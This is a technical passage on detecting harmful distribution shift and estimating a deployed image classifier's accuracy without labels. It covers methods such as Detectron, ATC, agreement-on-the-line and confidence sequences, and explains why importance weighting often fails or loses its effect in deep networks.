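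Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on two image shifts. A network's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, and another's fell from 93% to 81% on the new hospital in Camelyon17. The table gives the percentage of shifted samples that each method detected, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted ones:

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
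|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (disagreement) | 37 | 54 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| Detectron (entropy) | 35 | 56 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble (entropy) | 33 | 52 | 68 | 14 | 26 | 82 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 62 | 69 |
| Softmax outputs (BBSD) | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 59 |

Detectron nearly always detected the shift with only ten images from the new hospital, and no two-sample test in the comparison came close. Its advantage is less clear on CIFAR-10.1. With 10 or 20 images, it did no better than an ordinary ensemble (a group of networks that differ only in their random seeds), given standard errors of up to 5 points over 100 runs. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) built a later detector on the same idea in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, but they still describe Detectron as the best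 performer with fewer than 100 samples.

There is some evidence that Detectron detects harm rather than just difference. As Ginsberg and colleagues added copies, f's accuracy rose on the CIFAR images where no copy disagreed with it, so the images where a copy did disagree were disproportionately f's mistakes. But the CIFAR and Camelyon17 shifts lowered accuracy by similar amounts (10 and 12 points), and with ten images Detectron detected the CIFAR shift 37% of the time and the Camelyon17 shift 97% of the time. The Camelyon17 images from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast, which may have made that shift easier to detect.

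Every shift in these experiments was harmful, including a third one in tabular data on heart patients, so the results don't show how often Detectron raises an alarm on harmless shifts. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to images from the source. The formal definition of harm is also broad. A shift counts as harmful if some set of models that do well on the source disagree with each other more often on the target. A shift could therefore count as harmful even if the deployed model were right about every new image and the other models were wrong.

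Detectron can also miss harmful shifts. If the model family is too simple, the copies may be unable to disagree. Linear classifiers fit to a curved boundary, for instance, can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Large networks have the opposite problem, because with enough training they can memorize a different answer for any image. The disagreement rate then approaches 100% on both source and target images, so comparing the two can't reveal a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest fixing the amount of training so that disagreement on source images stays around 50%.

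Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD, a relative of Detectron, on harmless shifts. CALD briefly retrains the last layers of a network to disagree with its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a fixed set of labelled source examples. This retraining tends to make its answers on the labelled examples worse, but less so when the new batch is unfamiliar. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss on the labelled examples is unusually low.

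With one of the two networks tested, CALD raised an alarm on at least 99% of the batches from four harmful image shifts and a false alarm on only 3% of the CelebA batches. With the other network, it detected 19% of the shifted Camelyon17 batches and raised a false alarm on 73% of the CelebA batches. With both networks, it raised an alarm nearly every time on the bank and diabetes tables. The study used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each dataset. An engineer would not have such data, but a single fixed rate gave similar average detection. I think these results show only that disagreement is a better guide to harm than distance between images, and that it is still unreliable.

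### A correction to the disagreement loss

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in Detectron's loss that affects problems with more than two classes. In a ten-class problem, suppose one kind of image counts four times as much in the target term of the loss as in the source term. The copy should disagree with f on these images, because disagreeing improves the target term four times as much as it worsens the source term. But the loss is lowest when the copy gives f's class a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining nine classes, at about 8.9% each. The copy's most probable class is then still the one f predicted, so the two agree. The same thing happens whenever the ratio of target to source weight lies between 1 and C − 1, where C is the number of classes.

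That range is empty when there are two classes, so the Camelyon17 results are unaffected. CIFAR-10.1 has ten classes, so Detectron may have found less disagreement there than was possible.

Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement term with

d(x) = −log(1 − g(f(x)|x)),

which penalizes only the probability of f's class. In the example the best value for that class is still 20%, but the copy is now free to put the remaining 80% on a single other class and so disagree. Nothing in the formula forces it to. A copy that spreads the 80% evenly has exactly the same loss and still agrees with f, which is hard to square with the paper's proof that minimizing the new loss always maximizes disagreement.

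On heart-disease data with five severity classes, the new loss raised the AUC of the harmful-shift test from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. On eight image benchmarks, it found the most disagreement of the three losses compared in 87.5% of cases. However, Marchant and colleagues ran the harmful-shift test only on the heart data.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

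An alarm doesn't tell an engineer whether accuracy has fallen by 2 points or by 30. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tries to estimate the figure itself. It uses a score s(x) that is high when the model is confident, such as the maximum softmax probability. On labelled source images that played no part in training, it finds the threshold t at which the share of images below t equals the error rate:

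share of source images with s(x) < t = source error rate

estimated target error = share of target images with s(x) < t

Suppose the model errs on 8% of source images and 8% of them score below 0.62. If 23% of the target images score below 0.62, average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates the model's accuracy on the target images at 77%. This estimate is correct if the number of target images below the threshold equals the number the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same images.

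Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on corrupted images, re-collected versions of standard test sets, new subtypes of known classes and WILDS. They found that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate. Averaging the model's confidence works less well because a network that is well calibrated on source images is rarely well calibrated on new ones.

ATC still works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. The wildlife classifier that uses snow as a cue for foxes would be as confident at the new site as before, so ATC would estimate its accuracy on snowy pictures at about 90%, close to the old figure, when the true accuracy is 20%. This failure is especially serious for a monitor because the estimate stays high where the model has learned a misleading cue.

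Another approach compares models with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when the source and target accuracies of many networks lie close to a line, as the effective-robustness measure assumes, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on source and target data also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

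Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of source images agree on 76.8% of target images, and that the line fitted to all the pairs lowers agreement by 1 on the logit scale. A network with 95% source accuracy should then score about 87.5% on the target. The method requires a collection of trained networks, but it has a check that ATC lacks, because if the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the engineer knows not to trust the estimate. The method beat existing ones in the paper's experiments, which also suggest that the match between the accuracy and agreement lines is specific to neural networks. The paper does not claim that the pattern always holds. It could fail if every network in the collection has learned the snow cue, because the networks would still agree at the new site but all be wrong.

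Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg took a more cautious route in 2023 and computed an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. They train a critic g to agree with the model f on source images and disagree on target images, as Detectron does, and use

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + allowance for sampling.

If f has a source error of 5% and a critic disagrees with it on 22% of target images and 2% of source images, the limit on target error is 25% plus the allowance. The limit holds if the true labels differ from f's predictions no more than the worst critic does. If the critic's training loss misses some of the disagreement, the limit is too low, so the flaw that Marchant and colleagues found matters here too. When they repeated the experiments on 11 image benchmarks, the true error exceeded the strictest limits more often than it should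 have, even with the new loss.

These estimates can also detect shifts, but they may need more images. Ginsberg and colleagues tested Projection Norm, another estimator from 2022, on the CIFAR-10.1 shift. With 50 images, it detected the shift 39% of the time, compared with 92% for Detectron. It needed about 500 images to detect the shift almost every time.

### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

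All of these methods can fail because unlabeled images may not contain enough information to determine the error rate, and no better algorithm can fix that. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, for example, a shadow shows on the X-rays of 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so it appears on 45% of all images. A model that predicts illness whenever the shadow is present has an error rate of 15%. If the shadow appears on 66% of images one month, that figure alone is not enough to work out the new error rate.

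If this is covariate shift, the probability of illness is still 89% with the shadow and 18% without it. The error rate is then 0.66 × 11% + 0.34 × 18%, or 13.5%, slightly lower than before. If it is label shift, the share of ill patients has risen to 80%, but the shadow is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy. The model misses a fifth of the ill patients and wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy ones, so the error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

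The images are identical in the two cases. Any method that uses only the images and the source data must give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues use a similar example and prove a general result: without further assumptions, target accuracy can be determined only if the source data and the unlabelled target images together determine q(y|x). In that sense, finding the accuracy of an arbitrary model is as hard as finding the best possible model.

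If p(y|x) stays fixed, it is possible to tell whether a shift is harmful without target labels, but only inside the source support. If a tenth of the target images show fog that never occurred in training, and the model is 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the model behaves in fog, such as ATC's assumption that the model's confidence will fall in line with its accuracy.

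Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved related limits for every algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They consider three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some model in the family has a low error on both, and that p(y|x) stays fixed. Without similar inputs, the other two assumptions do not guarantee success. Similar inputs and a fixed p(y|x) are also not enough if no model in the family does well on both distributions.

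Monitoring without labels can still be useful. The theorems concern what is guaranteed in the worst case, and ATC and agreement between networks have worked on a wide range of real shifts. But this success is evidence only about the shifts researchers happened to collect, and an engineer cannot check from unlabelled images whether the next shift will be of the same kind.

### What a few labels add

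The hospital can answer its question directly with a small random audit, whether the cause is covariate shift, label shift or a change in what the labels mean. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 5% and someone labels 200 randomly chosen new images. An alarm at 16 or more errors has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and catches a doubling of the error rate about 86% of the time, a guarantee that unlabelled images can't provide in any number.

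If the shift affects only a few of the images, most of the images in a random sample will be unaffected, and labelling them reveals little about the shift. Rabanser and colleagues proposed labelling the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target data. Suppose a tenth of the images come from a faulty camera, and the model errs on 40% of those and 5% of the others. The overall error rate is 8.5%, so the model would misclassify about four of 50 randomly chosen images. Two or three errors are normal, so the difference could easily be chance. If the domain classifier selects 50 images and 45 of them come from the faulty camera, the model would misclassify about 18, far too many to be chance.

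The 18 errors in the 50 most unusual images are not an estimate of overall accuracy, which has fallen by only 3.5 points. These images may also be unusual for an irrelevant reason. A domain classifier might pick out pictures with a new date stamp, all of which the model handles well, and miss a harmful change elsewhere. It seems sensible to label some unusual images to find faults and some randomly chosen images to measure accuracy.

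Continuous monitoring also has to deal with the false alarms that build up over repeated tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas addressed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). Their tests ignore shifts that leave performance roughly intact, and allow engineers to check as often as they like without increasing the overall false-alarm rate. They rely on confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that hold at all times at once. The alarm condition is

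lower limit on target error > upper limit on source error + tolerance.

The simplest way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability δ over all future checks. After t labels, the lower limit is the observed error rate minus

√( ln(π²t² / 6δ) / 2t ).

With δ = 0.05, this margin is 9.3 points after 1,000 labels and 4.5 after 5,000. A single test planned in advance for 1,000 labels would need a margin of only 3.9 points, so allowing a check after every label more than doubles the margin in this crude version. More refined sequences have narrower margins. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay before an alarm is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

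A test of the average error since deployment can also be slow because a long period of low error hides a recent rise. If a model has processed 10,000 images with 5% errors and its error rate then jumps to 15%, it would take another 2,500 images for the average to reach 7%. Backward confidence sequences avoid this problem by starting from the newest observation and working back.

Labels from another model can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a deployed model's error rate. Suppose a larger model labels 10,000 new images, and the deployed model disagrees with it on 12% of them. On 200 random images with human labels as well, the deployed model's error rate is 11% by the larger model's labels and 8% by the human ones. Subtracting this 3-point difference from 12% gives an estimate of 9%. The correction removes the larger model's bias on average, however poor its labels are.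 If they are good, the estimate is also more precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to sequential monitoring, again with a controlled false-alarm rate.

All of these guarantees depend on which images get labels. If a hospital biopsies only the patients its model flags, it learns the true diagnosis only for those patients. It can then count false alarms precisely, but it can't tell how many sick patients the model missed.

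## Importance weighting and when it corrects the error

Importance weighting is meant to restore the accuracy lost to covariate shift, using the labelled images the engineer already has. Training gives each source image more or less weight depending on how common that kind of image is in the target data.

### The identity and its two conditions

Multiply the loss on each source image by its weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and take the average over the source:

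E_p[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ]

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) × q(x)/p(x) × ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ q(x) q(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) = R_q(f)

The sums run over all images and labels. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same derivation with integrals. Cancelling p(x) in the third line requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, so the target must lie inside the source support. The last line replaces p(y|x) with q(y|x), which are equal under the covariate shift assumption. If they differ, the weighted average estimates the risk for the target's images with the source's labelling rule. For the Leeds X-rays with the redefined positive class, it would estimate accuracy under the old definition.

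Importance-weighted training minimizes

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

in place of the ordinary average. The same weights also help to choose between finished models. In the earlier day and night example, model A beats model B on the source images, which mostly show day. With weights of 0.56 for day and 5 for night, the same images put B ahead, which is the correct order for an even target.

### Estimating the weights from unlabelled images

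For real photographs, w(x) is unknown and must be estimated from n source images x₁, …, xₙ and m unlabelled target images x′₁, …, x′ₘ. The usual methods estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating the two densities separately and dividing. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, advise against separate estimation because density estimation is hard in many dimensions. Division also magnifies the errors. If the true p(x) is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the weight comes out ten times too large.

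Kernel mean matching looks for the weights that make the source set resemble the target set as closely as possible. It measures the resemblance by maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic used earlier to detect shifts. With a kernel κ, it minimizes

(1/n²) Σ_{i,j} wᵢ wⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ_{i,j} wᵢ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The second term gives larger weights to source images that resemble many target images. The first term keeps a cluster of near-identical source images from all receiving large weights. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) adds the usual constraints that each weight lies between 0 and a limit B and that the average weight stays within a small tolerance of 1.

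The method computes weights only for the source images and doesn't provide a function for weighting new ones. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to choose the kernel width by cross-validation. Choosing the width by the final classifier's accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because an unbiased estimate of that accuracy already requires the weights.

Their own method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), fits a function:

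ŵ(x) = Σ_k α_k exp(−‖x − c_k‖² / 2σ²), with every α_k ≥ 0

The centres c_k are target images, since the weights tend to be large where target images are common. KLIEP chooses the α_k to maximize

Σ_j log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(xᵢ) = 1.

The objective raises the function at the target images, and the constraint prevents it from rising everywhere. This amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(x) to ŵ(x)p(x). To choose the width σ, the engineer sets aside some target images and keeps the value that gives them the highest average log weight. This needs no labels, and unlabelled target images are often plentiful.

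Least-squares fitting minimizes the average squared difference between ŵ(x) and w(x) over the source. It may seem to require the unknown w(x), but the square expands into

E_p[ŵ²] − 2 E_p[ŵ w] + E_p[w²].

The middle term equals −2 E_q[ŵ] by the weighting identity, and the last term does not depend on ŵ, so minimizing (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (2/m) Σ ŵ(x′ⱼ) is enough.

A domain classifier can also supply the weights. Let d(x) be the probability it gives that an image from the pooled set came from the target. By Bayes' rule, a perfect domain classifier outputs

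d(x) = m q(x) / ( n p(x) + m q(x) ),

and rearranging gives

w(x) = (n/m) × d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

If 100 of 1,000 source images and 250 of 500 target images were taken at night, a night image drawn from the combined set comes from the target with probability 250/350, so the odds are 2.5. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/500, the ratio of source to target images, gives the correct weight of 5.

This method can use any network, but it needs accurate probabilities, which a classifier may not provide even if it separates the two sets of images well. An output of 0.999 instead of 0.99 hardly affects classification, but it makes the weight about ten times as large. According to Kimura and Hino, all ratio estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart.

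### The cost in variance

Even with perfect weights, the weighted average is only right on average over many possible source samples. A single sample can be far off if a few images carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the training set has 900 day images and 100 night images, and the target is split evenly between day and night, each day image gets a weight of 0.56 and each night image a weight of 5. Across all images, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. With 990 day images and only 10 night images, the weights are 0.51 and 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40. One night image counts as much as 99 day images, so a single mislabelled night image can seriously distort training.

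Suppose the engineer uses these images to estimate the target error, which is actually 11%, of the model that errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. A thousand labelled target images would give a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. The weighted source images give 2.0 points with 100 night images and 6.3 points with 10. These standard errors are somewhat larger than the effective sample sizes imply (360 target images would give 1.6 points rather than 2.0), because this model errs more often on the images with large weights.

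The weighted estimate is also skewed. Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently too low, and skewness may be part of the reason. If only one source image in 1,000 shows night, 82% of samples of 1,000 images contain no misclassified night image. In those samples the estimate is near 1%, although the true error is 11%. In most of the others, a single misclassified night image pushes the estimate above 50%. The average over all samples is correct, but an engineer has only one sample, and its estimate will probably be too low.

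In 2010, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, put a limit on how far off the average can be. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1 and a largest weight of M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_q(f) ≤ weighted source average + 2M ln(1/δ) / 3n + √( 2 E_p[w²] ln(1/δ) / n )

The last term depends on n / E_p[w²], which is the effective sample size when the sample is large. At δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the two added terms come to 8 points without weights, 14 points with 100 night images and 49 points with 10. The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible pattern of errors. But Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with E_p[w²], so a better proof could not remove the dependence on the spread of the weights.

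Their examples show that weighting can fail even when the target lies inside the source support. Suppose the source and target are both normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Both cover the whole line, so the identity holds exactly. But the source sample contains very few points far from zero, and their enormous weights practically determine which model the algorithm selects. E_p[w²] is infinite if the target's standard deviation is at least √2 times the source's.

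Cortes and colleagues also ran a two-dimensional experiment in which the source and target were mixtures of Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the model trained with weights learned quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points.

### Clipping, flattening and averaging

The common remedies accept some bias in return for less variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold D with D. Flattening raises the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. Relative weights put a mixture of the two distributions in the denominator,

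q(x) / ( (1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x) ),

so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. Applied to the sample with 990 day and 10 night images, the remedies give:

| Weights | Day weight | Night weight | Night's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Full | 0.51 | 50 | 50% | 40 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 17% | 287 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 7.1 | 9% | 600 |
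| Relative (λ = 0.1) | 0.53 | 8.5 | 14% | 374 |

Half the target images are night scenes, so every remedy in the table leaves most of the shift uncorrected. With the clipped weights rescaled to average 1, the expected estimate of the model's target error is 5% instead of 11%.

Cortes and colleagues warn that clipping does not always improve performance. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that if the clipping threshold rises at a suitable rate as the sample grows, a clipped method can learn almost as fast as it would without covariate shift, even when the weights have no upper limit. The two positions are compatible because the suitable rate depends on properties of the unknown true function, so an engineer with 1,000 images can't work out from the theorem where to clip.

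The best exponent λ is equally hard to know in advance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, August 2026) proposes fitting a linear model with each of 11 exponents from 0 to 1 and averaging the fits, instead of choosing one exponent. The method sets each fit's share of the average by minimizing the sum of two terms. The first grows as the averaged predictions move away from those of the fully weighted model, which is nearly unbiased but noisy. The second penalizes variance and so favours weaker weighting.

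Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American birth records, predicting birth weight in 2024 from labelled records from 2016. The table shows how far each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each run, averaged over 1,000 runs and given in thousandths of a square kilogram:

| Labelled records | Averaging | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
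| 50 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(Averaging here uses the stronger of two variance penalties.)

On the birth records, full weighting did worst at every sample size, even worse than no weighting, and clipping the weights at the 90th percentile hardly helped, though the differences were small. In simulations with a model that was too simple, no weighting did well when the sample was small and the outcomes were noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. The study covers only linear models with a fixed number of inputs, so it gives little direct guidance for image classifiers.

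### When weighting improves the trained model

A straight line fitted to a curve shows what weighting can do. Let y = x², and let x take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Large values are rare in the source and common in the target:

| x | y | Source share | Target share | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
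| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

On the target, the mean squared error is 0.49 for the unweighted line and 0.19 for the weighted one. On the source, the figures are reversed. No line passes through all three points, so the weights determine where the fitted line is least accurate. If the model is a parabola instead, least squares finds the one that passes through all three points with either set of weights.

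Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* showed that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, the density ratios are the best weights when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, while uniform weights are best when the model is correctly specified. With a moderate sample, the best choice lies in between. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a line to 50 noisy points on a curve, they got the lowest target error by raising the density ratios to a power between 0 and 1.

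Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the correctly specified case. Suppose some parameter value θ* gives exactly the true label probabilities. For any image x, another value θ has a higher expected log loss than θ*, or at best the same, and the difference is

KL( p_θ*(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x) ) ≥ 0.

Since the parameters θ* are best for every image, they are also best for every mix of images. Weighting therefore doesn't change which parameters are best, and it usually makes the estimate of them noisier.

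Later researchers found that flexible methods, such as nearest neighbours, often did well under covariate shift without weights, which suggested that weighting might be obsolete. Gogolashvili and colleagues noticed that most of this work had assumed a well-specified model. They studied kernel ridge regression, which minimizes

(1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over a family of functions determined by the kernel. Here v(x) can be any weighting, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on complicated functions. Depending on the kernel, the family can be as small as the straight lines or large enough to approximate any continuous function.

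As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the member of the model family that is closest to the truth under the weighted distribution. That distribution is the source if the weights are uniform and the target if they are importance weights. If the family contains the true function, the fit approaches it under any reasonable weights. If it does not, the unweighted fit can keep an error that no amount of source data removes. Even a flexible family can lack the true function, for example if it contains only smooth functions and the truth has a jump. More parameters usually bring the family closer to the truth, which may be why large models suffer less from covariate shift.

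Their simulations support this. With a flexible Gaussian kernel and a smooth curve, the unweighted fit was slightly better, but weighting helped when the curve was almost a step. With a kernel that allows only straight lines, the unweighted fit followed the training data but predicted the target badly, and weighting clearly helped.

When the model is well specified, unweighted kernel methods can learn at the optimal rate if the importance weights are bounded. If the weights are unbounded but E_p[w²] is finite, *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that unweighted methods still converge to the right function, but are not guaranteed to do so at the optimal rate. A weighted version comes close to that rate.

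Importance weights can be useful for selecting a model even when they do little for training it. This matters for image networks, where the effect of the weights tends to fade during training. Engineers could use a more complex model instead of weighting, but Sugiyama and colleagues argue that too complex a model has high variance, so someone still has to choose the right complexity. Ordinary cross-validation, they add, chooses the complexity that suits the source distribution, not the target.

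### Why the weights explode on images

With real images, a domain classifier can often tell the source from the target almost perfectly, much as a network could recognize which hospital system an X-ray came from. Suppose a domain classifier is given 1,000 source and 1,000 target images. It assigns 990 of the source images a 0.1% chance of coming from the target, nine a 50% chance and one a 99% chance. The weights are then about 0.001, 1 and 99, and the effective sample size is 1.2. Nearly all the training signal comes from one image, which is probably unusual. The estimated weights are also wrong, because they average only 0.11, while true weights average 1 over the source.

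Many small shifts can together produce such extreme weights. If half the source images and 60% of the target images have some property, weighting for it gives E_p[w²] = 1.04, which reduces the effective sample size by only 4%. These factors multiply across independent properties. With 300 such properties, E_p[w²] is 1.04³⁰⁰, or about 129,000, and a million source images have an effective sample size of about eight. The properties don't have to affect the label, and could be traces of the lens, the compression software or the sensor noise.

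Better ratio estimation solves only part of the problem. Kimura and Hino describe telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target and estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair. A ratio of a million might become the product of six ratios of ten, each much easier to estimate. However, the final weight is still a million even when it is estimated accurately, so the variance remains.

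Many methods therefore compute the weights from features z = φ(x) instead of pixels. Fang and colleagues proved that the ratio stays the same if the feature map is fixed, deterministic and invertible. This makes features easier to work with, but the true weights are just as extreme as before, and they become less extreme only if the features discard some information.

The features z can omit anything in the image that is irrelevant to the label. If p(y|x) depends on the image x only through z, and the model also predicts from z alone, then z and y satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and the identity holds with w(z) = q(z)/p(z). These weights vary less than w(x), because w(z) is the average of w(x) over all source images with the same features.

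The correction fails if the features leave out information that determines the label, as in the wildlife network that relied on snow. Weights based on snow can change how much snowy pictures count, but 90% of the weighted snowy pictures will still show a fox, compared with 20% at the new site.

Fang and colleagues point out that good features are hard to get because the weights depend on features from a well-trained classifier, and training that classifier well for the target depends on the weights. When they took the features from a network trained without weights, the result was only slightly better than using no features. They proposed instead using the current network to compute new weights for each small batch of training images before updating the network. One version of this method matches the losses on source images to the losses on a small set of target images, which requires labels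 for that set.

Another approach is to train the network to produce similar features for source and target images. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses importance weights to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the target data, and notes that a few images with large weights can make the estimate's variance very high. Similar features shrink the largest weights and so reduce this variance. But a network can also make features similar by discarding information about the label, and the smaller weights would not reveal that loss.

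An engineer who knows what has changed can use a much simpler feature, such as the time of day. The day and night example does this, and it works because night images are assumed to be alike in both settings. If nights in the new city are also rainier, giving every night image a weight of 5 produces the wrong mix of wet and dry roads. Adding rain as a second feature corrects the mix, but if only five of the 100 night images show rain, those five must represent all the rainy nights in the target.

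## Why importance weights lose their effect in deep networks

Importance weights change a trained model by changing which errors it makes. A large neural network can usually fit every training image, and once it does, there are no training errors left for the weights to shift from some images to others. Even perfectly estimated weights may then have almost no influence on the finished model, however badly it performs on the target.

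### Cats, dogs and class weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, demonstrated this with a small convolutional network that learned to tell cats from dogs. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each animal and reduced the loss on one class by a constant factor, testing 17 weight ratios between the classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained the network with nine random seeds at each ratio, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

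Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most ratios the weighted networks ended up indistinguishable from unweighted ones. They also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. (The 82% is slightly flattering, because it compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the random variation.)

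Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped, to address the objection that a well-specified model does not need weights, since a picture of a cat shows a cat whatever the class mix. With the flipped labels, no rule could predict every label in general, but the network could still memorize the wrong labels in its training set, and the weights still had little effect. The weights therefore lose their effect when the network fits its training sample, whether or not it has found the true relation between image and label. A network can fit the sample perfectly and still be wrong about many target images.

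An L2 penalty, which keeps a network's parameters small, restored some of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. In a residual network, importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalization. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

Removing training images had a different effect from giving them less weight. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the training images of one animal, the networks assigned more test images to the other. Importance weights are meant to correct such an imbalance, but reducing the weight of the more common class by the same factor did not restore the balance.

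These were class weights, so the experiment tests label shift. Importance weights for covariate shift depend on the image instead of the label, and the result applies to them only if they lose their effect for the same reason. Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and found that the weights' effect had disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also tried to test covariate shift directly by training networks to tell animals from vehicles, with the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, differing between training and testing. But all the networks, including those trained without shift, scored about 50.3%, which is close to chance on a task that should be easy, so the test can't be used to judge weighting.

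### One exact fit, whatever the weights

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved why weights lose their effect, starting with a linear model f(x) = θ·x that has more parameters than training examples. With squared loss, weights qᵢ and step size η, each step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ + η Σ qᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ) xᵢ

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. If θ starts at zero, it therefore stays in their span, the set of all vectors of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The importance weights change the multiples but cannot move θ out of the span.

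If the inputs are linearly independent, the span contains exactly one θ that fits every example. Suppose it contained two, u and v. Both give the same output on every training input, so (u − v)·xᵢ = 0 for each i. But u − v is itself a combination of the xᵢ, so its product with itself is also zero, which means that u = v. If the training error goes to zero, gradient descent must therefore end at this one solution, whatever the weights. (With a different starting point, the same argument applies to the change in θ.)

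Take two training inputs, (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label 0, and start from zero. Any θ in the span has the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, and the model ends at

θ = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3).

The weights do affect the route. With a step size of 0.5, the predictions for the two inputs are:

| Weights | After 2 steps | After 100 steps |
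|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.97 and 0.45 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.17 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

After two steps, each model fits the example with the larger weight much more closely. After 100 steps, the two models are practically the same.

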